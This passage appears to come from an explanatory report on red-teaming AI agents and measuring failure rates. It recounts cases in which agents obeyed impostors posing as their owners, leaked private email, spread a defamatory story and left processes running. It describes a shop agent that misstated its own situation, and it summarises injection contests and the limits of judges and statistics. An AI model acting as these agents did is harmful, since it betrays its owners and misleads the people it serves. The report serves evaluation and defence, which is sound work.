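The last part depended on memory. Ash based the post on what had happened the day before, and another agent then made an accusation because of that post. A benchmark that starts every item with a clean copy of the system would have ended before the post or the accusation.

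Fixed tests can cover some of this. Shapira and colleagues describe OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark that gives agents real tools and more than 350 multi-turn tasks, some involving other people. Rules check the final state of the system, and a language model judges the steps that led to it. Such a benchmark could now include a mailbox with a second copy and no delete command, but its author would have had to think of that combination in advance, and Shapira hadn't. Ash did fairly well on her original question, since it never disclosed the password, but she found the more serious failure because she was free to ask for something else.

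### The other ten cases

In three cases, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. Doug and Mira ran commands and handled files for Shapira without involving their owner. Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine unrelated ones. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in its owner's mail, but disclosed it as part of a whole email. In the most damaging of the three cases, Ash turned away a researcher posing as Wendler, then accepted the same impostor in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier refusals. It overwrote its memory and instruction files at the impostor's request.

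The refusals in these cases were sometimes odd. When a non-owner asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and declined, but revealed the owner's private email address in the process.

In another case, a tester kept up emotional pressure on Ash, which had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex Loftus, complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered as insufficient. Ash removed the names from its memory files, offered to delete its long-term memory, withdrew that offer, and finally agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new wrote to it because it had no way of ignoring messages. Wendler ended the episode by telling Ash that the server was its own. This case is harder to judge than the impostor's because the complaint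 was justified, at least at the start, and an assistant that made no amends would also have failed.

Two cases concern wasted resources. In the first, a non-owner asked Ash to monitor a file, and Ash started two background programs with no instruction to stop, reported that the setup was complete and left them running. Another test in that case had Ash and Flux answer each other's messages, and Flux scheduled a task to check for new ones indefinitely. In the second case, Shapira sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. That is only about 100 megabytes, so the failure reflects the server's limits at least as much as the agents' behavior. The agents contributed by keeping a growing file on Shapira and not telling the owner about the load.

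In two further cases, harm spread from one agent to others. In the first, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules in an online document that the researcher could keep editing. Acting on later additions, Ash removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being told to. The second case took place on 19 February, after the two weeks ended. Shapira posed as Wendler and gave Ash a false, defamatory story about an invented person. Ash emailed the story to its contacts, and within minutes several participants were asking her about the message.

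Quinn's case involved no attack. Its replies broke off with "unknown error" when its user asked about the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and about research on censorship in language models. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the model's provider, which is plausible because the error occurred repeatedly on sensitive topics. The weights of Quinn's model, Kimi K2.5, are public, so they could have checked this by running it on someone else's computers, but they do not report doing so.

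The remaining case is a success. Doug had learned to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira, whose machine lacked the necessary browser. The two exchanged error reports until they found a method that worked. The main paper lists this among its eleven principal cases, but the project's website, by Shapira and colleagues, lists it as safe behaviour and so has ten vulnerabilities.

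Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the lack of what they call a stakeholder model, a reliable representation of whom the agents served, who else was involved and what they owed to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had written most recently, urgently or forcefully. This explanation fits the cases about authority and pressure well. It explains less about the background programs, which Shapira and colleagues attribute separately to the agents' failure to recognise the limits of their own competence and resources.

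### Where the agents held firm

Five more cases did not go as the testers had planned. Ash refused more than 14 variations of disguised instructions. It also refused to forge the sender of an email, even when Shapira told it the exercise was harmless. Jarvis, which had disclosed its owner's bank details, would not alter them in the stored mail.

The other two successes were partial. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as extra evidence. In the last case, Doug refused a request from Shapira to move a file, while Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about Shapira, and Mira replied that it would stop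 complying with such requests.

Doug's answer to the supposed owner is also relevant to evaluation awareness. It began, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't." The agent considered that it might be in a test even though the email and chat server were real. That was a reasonable guess, since the agents belonged to an AI laboratory and corresponded with its staff.

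The project's paper and website describe these cases differently. The paper lists them as failed attempts, meaning that the experiment did not show the vulnerability the testers were looking for. The website says this "inverts the finding", because the agents got it right. Both descriptions are fair, but a handful of refusals is not evidence of general robustness. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded. If the study had ended a few days earlier, the impersonation case might have been counted among the agents' successes.

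### What checking the logs changed

The researchers later compared their paper with the agents' logs while preparing the web version. Several accounts changed.

| Episode | First account | After comparison with the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ash's reset | In places, the loss of the owner's whole mail server | The loss of a local email program |
| Ash and Flux answering each other | At least nine days | About an hour, after which the agents stopped by themselves |
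| Rules in an editable document | Ash readily complied | Ash refused about half the time, and the researcher reworded the rules until it complied |
| Doug's warning to Mira | The agents agreed on a safer policy | No lasting record of the policy in Mira's memory files |

Most of these corrections make the agents look better, and one removes a counterexample. The exchange between Ash and Flux was meant to show that an outsider could trap agents in an endless conversation, but it doesn't show that if the agents ended it after an hour. The background programs with no stopping condition are still evidence of a related problem. Whether an example is sound can depend on details that even the people who were there got wrong.

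Ash eventually complied in every instance, so the correction about the editable document changes how difficult the attack appears, but not whether the vulnerability exists. "Readily complied" suggests that an attacker needs one attempt, while the corrected account describes someone who read the refusals and adjusted the wording in response. An owner would want to know this when deciding how much to worry.

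### The limits of the study

The testers were volunteers, most or all of them AI researchers, and many knew each other and the agents' owners. They could probably predict a language model's weaknesses better than most people. But their methods were mostly ordinary conversation, such as complaints, urgency and false claims of identity, so an attacker without their training could have done much the same. The larger problem is that the testers, owners and authors overlapped, and no outside judge decided what counted as a failure. Shapira, the paper's lead author, tested the agents in many of the cases.

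The study doesn't support a comparison between the two models. Agents on Kimi K2.5 account for most of the serious failures, but they also received most of the attention. One of them, Ash, appears in nine of the sixteen cases. The Kimi agents and the Claude agents were also on different servers, with different owners and different people writing to them. Any of these factors could explain a difference in behaviour.

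The faulty installation contributed to some failures. If Ash had had a delete command, it would have had little reason to consider a reset. But repairs to the software did not end the failures. The episode with the editable document began on 11 February and the false story went out on 19 February, both after the mid-study upgrade, which the paper dates to 10 February and the website to 8 February.

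The study had no comparison group, such as a second set of agents with fewer permissions or a human assistant in the same position. People also fall for impostors and forward emails they shouldn't, and Shapira and colleagues remark that Doug and Mira's circular check resembles the behaviour of a typical user with little security awareness. Without a comparison, a reader cannot tell how much riskier these agents were than the alternatives, or which permission it would have helped most to remove.

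The cases are also selected. Shapira and colleagues say they went through many iterations and did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so the eleven principal cases and five further ones do not imply a failure rate of eleven in sixteen.

They respond to most of these criticisms by saying that they were not trying to measure such things. They describe the study as an early warning about a system at an early stage of development, and say its main contribution is to identify how autonomy and delegated authority create risks. That is a good answer to the complaint about failure rates, but it is less convincing where the paper draws general conclusions about agents from its cases.

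The most important of these conclusions is that better engineering could fix some failures, while others may need a different design. A missing delete command is in the first group. The impersonation is partly in that group too, because having the owner's permanent Discord number in Ash's instructions would have helped it recognise him across channels. Shapira and colleagues put the inability to distinguish instructions from other text in the second group. A language model receives its owner's orders, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks who is entitled to give orders. This argument is serious, but it rests on how language models work, and the sixteen cases could only illustrate it, not establish it by themselves.

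The study's website lists coverage in *Science*, *WIRED*, *Die Zeit* and other outlets. It also lists an issue of the newsletter *Import AI* in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that "agent ecologies are the frontier" of AI evaluation. One outlet described the project as the work of 38 red-teaming researchers, but 38 is the number of authors, not testers. The website lists no replication by another group. The closest thing to a check on the findings is the researchers' own comparison with the logs.

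### Realism without an attack

Some of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* happened without a hostile tester. They came from giving an agent a vague instruction, real tools and enough time. One agent kept answering the same emails, though nobody had tricked it into doing so. The agent Ash publicly named six researchers while carrying out an ordinary request for a summary, before anyone began to pressure it.

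Project Vend, a trial that Anthropic ran with the AI safety company Andon Labs in 2025, offers more evidence of this kind. For about a month, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. It chose products, set prices, kept notes and dealt with customers over the office's chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The organisers wanted to find out whether a model could run a business, and had not designed the trial as an attack.

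The shop lost money. The agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and turned down a customer's offer of $100 for soft drinks that sold online for $15. Customers talked it into discounts. After one pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, the agent announced it would end the discounts, then offered them again within days. Towards the end of March, it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and on 1 April it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

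Several of these failures resemble those of Ash and the other agents. The shop agent made false statements about its own situation, announced decisions it did not keep to, and gave in to whoever was asking. A long-running task with real customers seems to be enough to bring out such behaviour. The shop's main failures included nothing close to the impersonation of an owner, the planted rules or the gradual extraction of private mail. Those attacks required someone who wanted the agent to fail and kept trying after a refusal.

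The contrast is only approximate, because the two projects used different models and tasks, and because some of Anthropic's employees tried to make Project Vend's agent misbehave. The agent refused their requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. A proper test would give identical agents to two groups, ask one group to use them for ordinary work and the other to try to break them, and compare the findings. Dinan and colleagues' study of offensive messages made a similar comparison, but only for single messages.

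## What do more participants and more time add?

Twenty testers took about two weeks to find the failures reported in *Agents of Chaos*. Other organisers have recruited hundreds or thousands of people, who reliably produced more attempts and more recorded failures. Whether they also found more kinds of failure depended on who they were, what the organiser rewarded and how long they stayed.

### Three large exercises

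*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise that Anthropic ran from November 2021 to June 2022. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to chat with language models and get them to say harmful things. The testers chose their own topics, saw two replies at every turn and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The models are long obsolete, but HELM Safety's AnthropicRedTeam test still draws on the 38,961 conversations.

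The second exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers' first count, published as *Generative Red Team Challenge*, lists 2,244 participants, including 220 students flown in from 18 states. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 set challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to invent a law.

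Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, held the third contest with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 scenarios in which a model worked as an agent with simulated tools. Participants tried to make the model break a stated rule, such as by disclosing another patient's medical records.

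| | Anthropic, 2021–22 | DEF CON 31, 2023 | Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 324 crowdworkers | 2,244 convention visitors and students | Almost 2,000, through an open online contest |
| Systems | Chat models of four types and three sizes | Eight chat systems | 22 models acting as agents |
| Goal | Any harmful reply | 21 set challenges | 44 scenarios with set goals |
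| Reward | $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | Points, and a $4,500 graphics card for each of three winners | $171,800 in prizes |
| Time | Eight months, at the workers' own pace | Two and a half days, 50 minutes each | Four weeks |
| Volume | 38,961 attacks | 17,469 conversations | About 1.8 million attempts |
| Counted failures | About 35 per cent of attacks | 2,702 of 6,384 submissions | More than 62,000 |

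Readers can't use the bottom row to rank the exercises, because each exercise used a different judge and a different unit. Anthropic's 35 per cent comes from the testers' own ratings. When three reviewers also rated 1,000 of the transcripts, agreement among the four raters, including the tester, was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Gray Swan reports an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent per user session, but the rate per attempt is about 3.4 per cent. The DEF CON slides list an acceptance rate of 45.39 per cent and 3.82 conversations per person, but the totals in the same slides give 42.3 per cent and 7.8.

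### A few people do most of the finding

About 50 of Anthropic's 324 testers made about 80 per cent of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some testers were also more skilled and drew consistently worse replies. When Ganguli and colleagues adjusted statistically for these differences, their main comparisons between models held up. But the adjustment couldn't widen the range of attacks, so the AnthropicRedTeam test still largely measures how a model responds to the ideas of about 50 people.

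Results were similarly uneven on Crucible, a website of security puzzles built around language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that 41.1 per cent of its users never solved a puzzle. DEF CON was probably more even, since its three winners supplied only 58 of the 2,702 accepted submissions, about 2 per cent, and a 50-minute slot gave a participant little time to get far ahead of the others.

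A large open call is partly a way of recruiting, because an organiser who can't predict who will be good at red-teaming can invite 2,000 people and find out. Another hundred participants would then add little, unless one of them is exceptional or they know something the others don't.

More attempts keep producing more successes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan contest with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Participants tried to hijack an agent through material it read, such as an email or a web page, without its final answer revealing the attack. They made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. On every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

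Some attack strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models, so a thousand further successful attacks may contain very few new ideas. Gray Swan has continued the series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty on production agents.

### Knowledge, language and culture

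Anthropic's crowdworkers left some areas untested. None of them attacked the models' ability to write code, although the models were trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff, probing informally, found a class of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. Subject knowledge also affects how well testers can judge answers. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether those testers could tell a working answer from a plausible wrong one.

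Anthropic's testers were also fairly uniform. Of the 115 who completed a demographic survey, about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check whether testers' backgrounds affected what they found. *STAR* (2024), which logged 1,614 hours of red-teaming, used a more mixed group, though all of its participants lived in the United States. Black or African American people made up 24.3 per cent of that group, compared with about 9 per cent in Anthropic's survey.

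The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes two rounds of testing. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. They worked once in English and once in a regional language, and wrote as ordinary users would. In half a day they flagged 2,209 responses, of which annotators accepted 1,335, or about 25 per expert. In an online round the next month, 308 participants had 12 days and produced 1,887 accepted findings, or about six each. The experts' higher average may be due to their expertise, but also to the fixed session or the presence of colleagues.

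Local knowledge changed what the experts looked for. IMDA started from the nine categories in the bias test BBQ, which reflects American concerns. The Indian experts put caste first, which is not one of the nine, and the Vietnamese experts raised bias against the young. Recognising a failure sometimes required local knowledge too. A Thai team told a model that an idiom describes stubborn old women, and the model repeated this false, insulting explanation. Thais often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced. A judge who didn't know the idiom would probably have passed the reply.

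In IMDA's comparison of languages, annotators accepted 67.2 per cent of the responses flagged in regional languages and 49.2 per cent of those flagged in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that the testers' fluency and other factors may have contributed. Some of the gap may also come from stricter marking, because IMDA's staff scored the English responses and an annotator from each country scored the others. Both figures leave out responses that the testers didn't flag, so neither is a failure rate.

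A second challenge, on apps that leak protected data, had more than 80 participants from 14 countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 1.09 hours to extract the data from an app in English and got it instantly from the same app in Khmer. This suggests that such a gap can occur, but it is one person's result on one app. IMDA doesn't mention which language came first, so practice could account for some of the difference.

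### What people look for when there is a prize

Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations. Some wrote one template and reused it with different words, which raised their hourly earnings but added almost nothing to the range of attacks. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this reuse to the pay scheme. They paid an hourly rate to the people who later reviewed the transcripts.

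In Singapore, a finding earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two and one point if it took three. IMDA wanted short exchanges because it planned to build a benchmark from them. It reports that 86.1 per cent of the accepted findings took a single prompt, as a sign of how easily bias appears. That figure is hard to interpret because the scoring gave testers good reason to submit single-prompt failures and drop anything slower. The experiment also couldn't have recorded a bias that emerged over ten turns. But bonus points for covering several categories and for unusual approaches did encourage breadth.

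DEF CON's contestants could choose among the 21 challenges, and they devoted 2,350 conversations to the credit card number and 191 to "overcorrection", showing that a model treated a majority and a minority group inconsistently. A credit card number is easy to recognise, but showing inconsistent treatment takes at least two careful questions and an argument. Feffer and colleagues noticed the same drift toward easier challenges in other timed exercises. The low count for overcorrection is therefore weak evidence of how often models treat groups inconsistently.

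Gray Swan split its 2025 prize money across several leaderboards to encourage varied strategies, with rewards for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. The prize for being first gives people a reason to try something untouched, but they can also compete for the highest total by reusing what already works. None of the prizes specifically rewarded finding a failure that takes a week to develop.

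Public red-teaming events have purposes besides finding failures. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They conclude that such events help teach the public how models fail, but let the public test only systems that companies have already built. DEF CON's yield of 1.2 accepted submissions per person is a poor measure of how much participants learned.

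### What time adds, and what it confuses

With more time, testers can learn how a system behaves and keep trying. On Crucible, 1.97 per cent of queries succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79 per cent of the puzzles they attempted. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) covers 137,063 chats in which teams tried to extract a secret from a defended model. Teams succeeded more often in longer conversations.

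These figures don't prove that persistence was the cause. People who are making progress tend to continue, which makes successful conversations longer. On Crucible, the median time was 22 minutes for solved puzzles and 42 minutes for unsolved ones. Someone who has found nothing after half an hour may need a different idea more than they need extra time.

A tester can get an idea for an attack from someone else. Several people failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, and a tester who hears about earlier failed attempts doesn't have to repeat them. More time can also expose failures that depend on earlier events, such as Ash's public post about what had happened the previous day, which could not have occurred in a 50-minute slot.

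Longer studies also give the system, the tasks and the testers time to change. Gray Swan added new scenarios every week in 2025, so a rising count could reflect the new material as much as growing skill. OpenAI's o3 joined late, when participants had already practised on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. If testers who find nothing drop out, the group's average skill rises even though no one has learned anything.

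The most awkward change is an update to the model itself. A new kind of failure found in the third week may have been there from the start, or the developer may have introduced it the day before. An organiser can partly separate the two by keeping a sample of first-week attacks and rerunning them unchanged, several times each, at the end. If they succeed much more or less often than before, the system has changed. If they don't, the testers more likely found failures that were already there.

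### How many kinds of failure are still missing?

An organiser has to decide whether another week is worth the money. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method for this from ecology. An ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest catches the common species many times and misses many of the rare ones. *STADS* treats automated software testing as the same problem, with test inputs in place of insects and program behaviours in place of species. Its central hypothesis is that the rare species already found provide information about those still missing.

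Take an invented red-teaming exercise with 200 reports that cover 40 types of failure. Twelve types appear in exactly one report and eight in exactly two. The Good-Turing estimate, which Böhme uses, gives the chance that the next report will be of a new type:

12/200 = 0.06, or 6 per cent.

This is because a report whose type occurs only once would have been a discovery had it come last, since none of the other 199 reports has that type. Setting aside each report in turn gives 12 such discoveries in 200. The relationship can also be shown algebraically. If a type has probability p, the chance that it is absent from the first n − 1 reports and then appears in the nth is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it appears exactly once in n reports is n times that. Summing these probabilities over all types shows that the expected number of types seen once, divided by n, equals the chance that the last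 report is a discovery.

A second estimate, Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the number of types that nobody has reported yet. With f₁ types seen once and f₂ seen twice, it is

f₁²/(2f₂) = 12²/(2 × 8) = 9.

If all the rare types are equally rare and each turns up λ times on average in 200 reports, the numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice should be roughly in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. With 12 types seen once and eight seen twice, λ is 4/3, which gives nine unseen types (12 divided by 4/3). If some types are much rarer than others, more than nine will be missing, so the estimate is a minimum. On this estimate, the exercise found 40 of at least 49 types. If exactly nine remain and they are equally rare, another 100 reports should uncover about four of them.

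These sums assume that reports are independent draws from a fixed population of failures, that the model stays the same, and that everyone sorts reports into types the same way. A prize contest can break all these assumptions.

Suppose the organiser pays per report, and the people who found six of the types reported only once each send in two near-copies. There are now 212 reports, and only six types have been reported once. The Good-Turing estimate drops to 6/212, or 2.8 per cent, and the Chao1 estimate drops to about two unseen types. The near-copies make the exercise look nearly finished, though they reveal nothing new about the model.

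A bounty that pays only for the first report of each type has the opposite effect. If nobody sends duplicates, the organiser receives 40 reports of 40 types, each seen once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report is a new type is then 100 per cent, and the Chao1 formula divides by zero because no type was seen twice.

Adaptive search doesn't necessarily make the estimates unreliable. Böhme tested them on AFL, a program that generates inputs and uses the results to choose later ones. In runs on six pieces of open-source software, totaling 8.2 months, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. This offers some reassurance about adaptation, but the experiment didn't test the effects of prizes, news of a rival's success or discouragement, because none of these affect AFL.

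Counting testers instead of reports would solve part of the problem. A type would count as "seen once" if only one person found it, however many copies that person sent, which would remove the six sets of near-copies from the example above. Böhme outlines a version of his framework in which one sample can contain several species, just as one tester can find several types. Counting testers wouldn't help much if they had been sharing ideas, and with 50 people doing most of the testing, the effective sample would be small.

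Even a sound estimate covers only failures that the same kind of tester might find using the same methods. More reports from Anthropic's crowd would have revealed little about caste bias in Hindi. The 6 per cent figure refers to the next report and doesn't measure how often an ordinary user will encounter a failure.

### What the work does to testers

More testing also means more people spend hours with cruel or frightening text. Much of the concern about this comes from the experience of content moderators, who review such material for online platforms. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that repeated exposure to traumatic content at work is among the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, and that moderators have relied on this in lawsuits against their employers. It also cites a study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced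 similar psychological challenges. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes an added strain on red-teamers, who act out a role and help create the disturbing material, then write up how harmful it was and start again.

There are few direct measurements of how this work affects people, and those from Anthropic's exercise are fairly positive. Ganguli and colleagues asked people who reviewed finished transcripts how strongly they felt each of ten emotions, on a scale from 0 to 4. "Upset" averaged 0.31 and "attentive" 1.73, and some reviewers wrote that the work was fun. The averages come from 49 responses by a pool of 15 people, who were paid hourly, shared a chat channel with the researchers and could skip a transcript after seeing a preview. They provide little evidence about the much larger group who wrote the attacks, or about anyone's state of mind months later.

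In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups targeted by stereotypes spent up to 45 minutes trying to draw harmful replies from a model. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts. On a standard workload questionnaire, effort averaged 8.4 and frustration 5.75, and one participant asked to stop ten minutes early. These scores don't show how much of the strain came from the content and how much from the difficulty of the task. Still, the people best placed to recognise a stereotype may also be the ones it hurts, so an organiser who recruits for lived experience takes on a greater duty of care.

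Measures that protect testers can also affect the findings. Anthropic encouraged its crowdworkers to stay within their own tolerance for risk and let them avoid any topic. In a tagged sample of their attacks, child abuse and self-harm were among the less common subjects. Some testers may have avoided these subjects, so the low counts are not evidence that the models handled them well. An organiser who needs these subjects covered can recruit people who have agreed to that work, pay them by the hour and let them stop without losing money.

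## What can each kind of result prove?

A safety test can find a failure, measure a failure rate or find nothing wrong. Recruiting more testers makes finding a failure more likely, but it doesn't change what each kind of result can prove.

### Finding a failure

A finding proves that a failure can happen, but only if the judge was right about it. Someone therefore has to read a flagged response before it can count as a finding. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses from two language models. One judge, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 58 responses, and the human annotator agreed on 13. Most of the other 45 were refusals, typically of requests about bombs or other weapons.

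Even a confirmed failure is weak evidence about how often a system fails. Suppose a system fails once in 520 independent trials. This suggests that its failure rate is higher than one in 10,000 but lower than one in 100, since a rate of one in 100 would produce about five failures on average.

A failure found by red-teaming does not show that a system is worse than its rival unless someone has tested the rival just as hard. A developer can still repair the fault without knowing how often it occurs, and if the harm is severe enough, one failure may justify delaying a release. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons of attack success rates, but they exempt this use of red-teaming.

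### Measuring a rate

A failure rate shows how often a model fails on the test items and estimates how often it would fail on similar ones, with uncertainty given by the standard error. Detecting a small difference between rates therefore requires a large test. Kaur calculates that a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect a drop in failures from 1 to 0.5 per cent only 22.6 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

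Larger tests don't make two attack success rates comparable if the rates measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging a new medical treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, which no doctor would do however many patients took part. They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each reported rate is a good estimate of its quantity (measurement validity). In their view, many published comparisons fail one or both conditions.

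**Tries.** A success rate for single tries can't be reliably converted into a rate for several tries. If single tries succeed 10 per cent of the time, 65 per cent of requests will succeed at least once in ten independent tries, provided every request has the same chance of success. If ten requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 90 never do, the rate stays at 10 per cent however many tries the attacker gets. Other ways of spreading the successes across the requests give ten-try rates between these two. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings of two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20 per cent at most settings, while the rate over 49 tries changed a great deal.

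Chouldechova and colleagues also found a published comparison with this flaw. It reported success rates of 89 per cent for a new attack method and 31 per cent for an older one, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try. With 392 tries, even a method that works once in 100 attempts will succeed at least once 98 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they sent 160 plain requests 50 times each with no attack method, at a setting that makes replies unusually random, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of the requests. For the same model, an earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 attack methods, though with a different judge.

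Some developers now report the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often the model resists all n of an attacker's attempts, as n increases. Older disclosures can be harder to use. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports failures on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can't work out the failure rate per response, which is what matters to a user who receives only one.

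A high success rate may also mean that the requests were harmless. That study of 17 methods reported success rates above 80 per cent for two OpenAI models on requests about political activities, and presented them as evidence of weak safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten requests in this category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for seven.

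The choice of requests can also favour one model over another. OpenAI's fixed set of attacks on GPT-6 Astra came from programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models do worse on it than Astra, as OpenAI says it expected. The gap therefore reflects both real improvement and the choice of attacks that the earlier models were known to fail.

**Judges.** A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the responses from each. The measured failure rates could nevertheless be 46 and 60 per cent. This happens if, for example, the judge misses 24 per cent of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its safe responses, but misses 10 per cent of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent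 of its safe responses.

Wan and colleagues found a real case in which two judges ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders. By the human labels, attacks succeeded on 4.2 per cent of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent of requests to Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily produce. The eight judges' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2's rate at 4.4 per cent and Llama 3's at 1.9 per cent, largely because it missed fake news and other misinformation from Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool put the rates at 3.5 per cent for Llama 2 and 7.7 per cent for Llama 3, because it flagged so many of Llama 3's refusals. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but a paper that used either judge alone could have named the wrong model as safer.

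The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent.

Wan and colleagues used one annotator and two small, old models, so these error rates may not apply elsewhere. But their review of 76 red-teaming papers suggests that the problem is common. Five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none, while most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the judge. Still, with all eight judges, a second attack method succeeded more often than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain a gap that large, though it may explain a gap of three points.

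### Finding nothing

The rule of three, which limits the failure rate to about 3/n after n clean trials, follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

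For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, because a system that failed more often would pass all 300 less than one time in 20. The probability that the system is below this limit is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

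A limit of 1 per cent may be far too high for a system in constant use. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass a test of 300 trials 74 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 independent uses, its chance of failing at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

An office that sends its assistant 50 requests a day would reach 1,000 uses in 20 working days. A product with a million uses a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The first two calculated columns below come from Kaur.

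| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials find nothing | Clean trials needed to put the 95% limit at this rate | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 10% |

The rule of three doesn't work when people choose their own attacks. Under Kaur's rule, their whole campaign counts as one trial, so the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

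The messages are also not a sample of ordinary use, so the test results can't establish that the system fails less often in use than under attack, though this may often be true. If Maria's assistant fails only when someone asks it to move a meeting, a tester could send 300 demands for her private mail without seeing a failure, while her colleagues, who mostly ask about meetings, would often see failures. Kaur proves that without some assumption linking the test to real use, a test with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in use.

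Benchmark prompts can also differ from what people actually send to chatbots. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real messages. Real attacks might look more like the benchmark prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

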